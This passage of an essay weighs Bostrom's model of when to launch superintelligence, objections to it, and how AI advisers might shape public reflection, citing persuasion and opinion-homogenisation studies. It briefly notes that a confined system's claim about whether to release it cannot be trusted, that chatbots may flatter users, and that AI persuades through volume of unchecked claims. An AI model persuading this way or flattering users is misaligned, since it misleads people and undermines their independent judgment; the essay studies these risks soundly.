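Safety research probably wouldn't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once engineers have an actual system to study, and to slow down when they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If it starts at 50%, people like Dora should pause for 1.3 years and then launch, even allowing for discounting and the diminishing value of extra years. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the system and then pause before using it fully. Hugo would also support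 a pause at that point, but under his rule it should last about 78 years.

People who share Dora's principle can also want different launch dates for themselves. Suppose the risk is 10% and halves every year. An eighty-year-old with eight years left should want to launch at once, and a twenty-year-old with sixty years left should want to wait 2.2 years. The real gap is probably wider, since this calculation uses the same chance of dying every year for the young person, when most of the danger comes late in life. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date for everyone.

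### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Some readers objected to the 97% limit. In a footnote, Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. In his arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Most of us would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because under the second the survivors could have descendants. The objection also applies to the model with delays, in which people facing a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year should wait about nine years and launch when it is still 32%.

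He replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add considerations that it leaves out. He also argued that the two deals might differ morally even if their outcomes were equal on paper, because killing a random part of the population is not the same as allowing technology to advance. A lottery that kills some people and gives others 1,400 years also leaves a huge inequality, which some people mind even when everyone had the same chance.

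The first reply is fair, but the objection still applies to launching at 32%. The second is weaker than it looks, because launching a superintelligence that kills people is also a way of killing them, whereas we would merely allow the deaths from ageing. Anyone who gives weight to the distinction between killing and allowing to die also has a reason to reject the surgery comparison. The reply about inequality assumes that it is better in one respect for everyone to die than for 3% to live. Some egalitarians accept this, but few people would let it decide whether humanity survives.

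Other objections concern what people care about besides their own years. An old person with grandchildren may want a later launch than her own interests would suggest. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, who need an early launch, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. They may cancel if people only want those they love to live longer. But many grandparents would refuse to gain years for themselves by putting a child at risk, and many parents hope for grandchildren, whom Dora's sum leaves out because they don't exist yet.

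Häggström objects more broadly that the calculation tracks people's wellbeing and ignores most of their preferences, including his own concern for future generations. He expects most people would think it absurd to be offered a thousand years of life in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey to support this, and nobody seems to have asked the question in that form. He also worries that policymakers will take the results literally, although Bostrom could reply that he was only exploring one perspective.

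Bostrom told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complex view and was worth working out separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible people equally. A reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The reader seems right about this, which suggests that many people are more like Ines than like Dora or Hugo. But Ines's verdict depends heavily on how much weight she gives to survival, so two people who both say they care about living people and humanity's future could still disagree about the last row of the table.

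Critics also complain that the paper treats superintelligence as almost the only way to avoid dying of old age. Bostrom does model what would happen if ordinary medicine cut death rates, and agrees that people should then wait longer, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He thinks progress on ageing has been slow so far. If medicine raised life expectancy to 200 years without superintelligence, Dora would wait 56 years in the bottom row instead of launching at once. Others point to possible outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the system. His model does not include these, and adding them would make all four people more cautious.

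Finally, in the model, one decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has this power and that no policy follows from his results alone. An attempted pause could become permanent or drive the work into secret or military projects. Either danger would give someone who wanted a delay a reason to oppose a particular way of getting it. These dangers are mostly factual matters, so Dora and Hugo could agree about them.

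### What reflection could settle

People who reflected with full information would agree on the table's factual inputs: today's risk, the speed of safety progress, the danger from war and pandemics, and how long people would live with and without superintelligence. Agreeing on these facts could end much of the disagreement even if nobody's values changed. In the rows with fast progress, the four people's waits differ by at most about five years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Dora would wait 74 years in the bottom row.

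Reflection might also change some of the nonfactual inputs. Someone who discounts later years may stop when she realizes she is counting her own life at 120 as almost worthless. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting when they compare moral goods. Other people may keep discounting later years without making any mistake. How much better life would be after the launch is partly a question of fact, but people would also have to decide what they want from a life that long. Someone who thinks seventy good years is enough has little to gain from the launch.

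It is harder to see how reflection would settle whose lives count, how much humanity's survival matters beyond the lives of its present members, or how much risk some people may impose on others. Dora and Hugo can each follow the other's argument without finding an error in their own. If the risk were 50% and falling fast, they might still compromise on launching after six years. That is later than Dora wants and earlier than Hugo wants, but neither would lose much. But in the bottom row, a compromise of 85 years would be useless to Dora because most people now alive would be dead by then.

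The four would agree completely if full information included knowing whether a launch on any given day would succeed. The risk on each day would then be either 0% or 100%, and all four would launch on the first day with no risk. They disagree because they know only the probability of success, and people deciding about the first superintelligence will know that at most.

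## Asking who would do the reflecting and what AI advice would do to it

Dora and Hugo could not find an error in each other's reasoning, but a much better reasoner might. Forethought thinks AI will very likely reason about ethics better than any human eventually, and may raise arguments no human would have thought of. Such AI would help people decide whether to build superintelligence only if it arrived before they decided.

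### The ordering problem

Suppose people would agree on whether to build superintelligence only after reflecting with the help of one. Then nobody can learn the answer until someone has built it. If the answer is that they should not have, it comes too late for anyone the launch has killed, and it is of little use to the survivors if they cannot switch the system off. Supporters can't justify building it by the agreement they expect afterwards, because opponents can just as easily expect everyone to agree that it was a mistake.

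Coherent extrapolated volition has this problem. Even if the launch went well, people would have to trust the system's account of what they would have concluded, and they had disagreed beforehand about whether anyone could trust such a system.

The problem disappears if either supposition is false. The first is false for a project that is certain to kill everyone, because nobody needs superhuman help to reject it. It is more plausible when the risk is 50% and falling slowly, a case in which Dora would launch at once and Hugo would wait 170 years. The second is less certain, because people might get enough help from AI systems well short of superintelligence.

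### What each way of reflecting gives up

In the long reflection, humans could avoid the ordering problem by doing all the thinking themselves and taking as long as they needed. However, at the death rate in Bostrom's model, one person in 40 each year, 71% of the people now alive would die during a fifty-year reflection. If war and pandemics add a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, as Hugo assumes, humanity would also have about a 5% chance of going extinct before it finished. Most of those who reached the verdict would have grown up during the reflection, so their agreement might partly result from new generations having different values. And if some moral questions are too hard for human brains, fifty years would not be enough to answer them.

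People could reflect faster with limited AI tools that ask questions and let people draw their own conclusions. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested such a tool with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

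The chatbot improved the discussions, and about 62% of the groups that used it scored above the median group that had watched the video. Writing alone did not detectably improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did. The language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions, which may have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing, although the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand. Over the whole experiment, opinions moved by about the same amount in all three conditions. But the chatbot's users reconsidered earlier, with 30% changing their rating before the discussion began, compared with 17% of those who watched the video.

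Seven minutes of good questions falls far short of the superhuman reasoning that the hardest disputes might need. More powerful tools could do more, but they would also bring their developers closer to building the superintelligence that people are still deciding whether to build. People might also come to depend on these tools. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine radiologists who always work with AI and gradually lose the skill to catch the errors it misses. People who always let AI weigh moral arguments for them could similarly stop noticing when it weighs them badly.

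The remaining option is to delegate the reflection to the superintelligence. Forethought expects that each person could then run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought, from different starting points and by different methods. This would be a very strong test of convergence, because it would show whether a person's final view depends on where she starts. But the results would come after superintelligence was built, so they could guide only later decisions, such as how to use distant galaxies.

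A developer might try to separate building the system from releasing it, by confining it first and asking it whether it should be released. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause before full use is similar. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can check what goals training has given such a system, so the developer would have little reason to believe its answer.

Delegation also takes the decision away from the people it affects. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people cooperate with an arrangement only while they accept it as legitimate, and that it loses legitimacy when it bypasses public deliberation. Even a correct verdict could seem to people like someone else's decision if they took no part in reaching it.

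### Agreement or sameness

AI advisers might help people reach agreement because they have no family, class or nationality to favour. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that a model trained on the writing of people of every kind might approach impartiality by combining their points of view. But he warns of "alignment-induced consensus". Developers train models to sound calm, acknowledge every side and recommend compromise, so a single moderate answer can hide the incompatible values behind people's judgments.

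An AI that takes a side can be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had helped choose the proposals and spent about eight hours preparing, moved opinion 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

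The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can produce. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached to compete with it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits, compared with 12 under them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

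Such an adviser could produce agreement on either side of a question. Suppose people are evenly split over a superintelligence project, and an AI argues for it to everyone, converting 48% of the opponents and losing no supporters. Support rises from 50% to 74%, and the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree falls from 50% to 38%. If the AI argued against the project with the same success, support would fall to 26%, but the chance of disagreement would again be 38%, so a researcher who measured only agreement would get the same result in both cases.

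*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that voice conversations with AI shifted people's opinions even when nobody had told the AI to persuade them. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports randomized experiments in which models with a particular moral outlook influenced their users' moral inclinations.

AI can also make people's written arguments more alike. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to stay neutral than people writing without AI, and their essays were much more similar to one another. People who used the chatbot lightly or ignored it wrote essays about as varied as those of people without access. But the heavy users chose to rely on it, so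 some may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

Their second test avoids that problem. The researchers took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and asked models from three companies to revise them. The students' own revisions had been small and varied in direction. The models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the advantages of the cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, and a model asked to fix the grammar reversed the claim.

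Abdulhai and colleagues also found signs that AI changes the standards people judge by. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2026, they compared a human review with one that detection software classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance and more to reproducibility and scalability, and their scores were a full point higher on average. But according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform without changing its core content.

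Sameness in AI advice matters because agreement is good evidence only if people reach it independently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) makes this point about forecasting. If many people consult the same three to five models, they may share the models' errors, and averaging their judgments won't cancel those errors out. Suppose 1,000 people estimate the risk from superintelligence, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by 0.3 points. If shared advisers cause a correlation of 0.3 between any two people's errors, the average will typically be off by 5.5 points, which is about as accurate as averaging three or four independent estimates.

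But conversations with AI don't always make opinions more alike. For *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed policy proposals with one of six leading chatbots, while the rest chatted about travel. The proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, including America in One Room. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a chatbot conversation as it had in the polls, which suggests that chatbots raise many of the considerations people would hear from one another.

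In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the chatbots did not narrow it. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly, though not significantly more than among the people who chatted about travel. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. If so, AI advisers could preserve disagreements that honest discussion would end.

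AI has done better at correcting false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot responded to the particular evidence each person gave. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was the same size two months later. A fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and rated nearly all of them true.

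But in 2026 Costello and other researchers reported that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. We can trust the 2024 result because somebody checked the model's claims, and people consulting an AI about superintelligence would need someone to check its claims too.

Chatbots can also help people understand the other side's arguments. Before the group discussions, participants whom Li and colleagues' chatbot had questioned reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than other participants did. The differences were small and mostly disappeared after the discussions, perhaps because talking to real opponents taught everyone the same thing.

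### Refusing to follow one's reflective self

Even if good advice would lead everyone's reflective self to the same verdict, people might still ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would see no sense in the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or regard their idealized self as undesirably alien.

Others might agree to reflect only within limits, for example by assuming that their religion is true or that human interests come first. Politicians already choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to achieve their goals rather than whether the goals are right. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* lists powerful people's preference for such advisers as one of the distortions in human values. The head of an AI company could likewise ask an AI adviser how to be the first to build superintelligence,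 and never ask whether to build it.

People might not be convinced even if their reflective selves explained their reasoning to them. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought might not persuade her in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

On the other side, *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) cites research in which people judged moral advice from language models trustworthy, perhaps more so than advice from ethicists. But people usually risk little by taking advice about an everyday dilemma. If an eighty-year-old's reflective self endorsed a fifty-year delay, she would have to give up her hope of a much longer life on the word of someone she will never become.

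A reflective self's agreement also isn't the consent Häggström asks for. Someone who refuses today can reasonably object if others endanger her because a model predicts she would agree after a million years of reflection.

### A checklist for reasoned agreement

If people come to agree about superintelligence, with or without AI advice, four checks can help show whether reasons persuaded them or they only gave in to pressure or copied others.

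| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Separate groups reach the view on their own | Members of each group become more alike, but the groups' averages stay as far apart as before |
| The view survives the strongest counterarguments | People have heard only one side, or refuse to listen to the other |
| The view does not depend on one adviser | Opinion shifts when people change advisers, or only people who use AI hold the view |
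| The view lasts when the pressure ends | Opinion drifts back once the conversations, rewards or threats stop |

Li and colleagues found that the distance between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. The narrowing alone could mean that each group settled on its own compromise. But on two of the three policies, average opinion across all the conditions also moved about a third of a point in the same direction. Compromise is a weaker explanation for that shift, though the briefing may have contributed, since all the groups discussing a policy had read the same one.

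Advisers who agree with people, or who present both sides mildly, may not test a view very hard. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a study of 83 people, 59% changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. But a chatbot that always disagrees argues against supporters and opponents alike, so some people may have given in to pressure rather than to better reasons. It would be fairer to give everyone the best case for each side and see which view they keep.

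An idea can also survive counterarguments for bad reasons. Forethought worries about "epistemic black holes", ideas that people adopt merely by considering them and then cannot give up. People who held such an idea would reject every counterargument, so testers should also ask people who have heard the case for it and remained unconvinced.

Switching between popular chatbots is a weak test of whether a view depends on its adviser, because the six that Hewitt and colleagues compared influenced opinion in nearly the same way. A stronger test would have some groups reflect without AI, and could give others assistants that adapt to each person. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) finds in a mathematical model that personalized assistants can preserve variety among writers, while a shared one reduces it. If people still agreed under these conditions, a shared adviser could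 not be the reason, though the assistants would have to avoid flattering their users.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, and 2,782 responded. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the agreement from such a campaign would therefore have disappeared within a year. By contrast, opposition to slavery outlasted the naval pressure that helped spread it.

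Organizers could send participants a written summary of both sides' arguments a year later, with no persuader present, to test whether a view faded because the pressure ended or because people forgot the arguments. If the view came back, it probably rested on the arguments.

This last check is the hardest to apply to superintelligence, because people have to wait while it runs. Some participants, mostly old people with reason to oppose a delay, would die in the meantime. A consensus in favour of waiting could therefore seem to grow stronger only because some of the people who disagreed had died.
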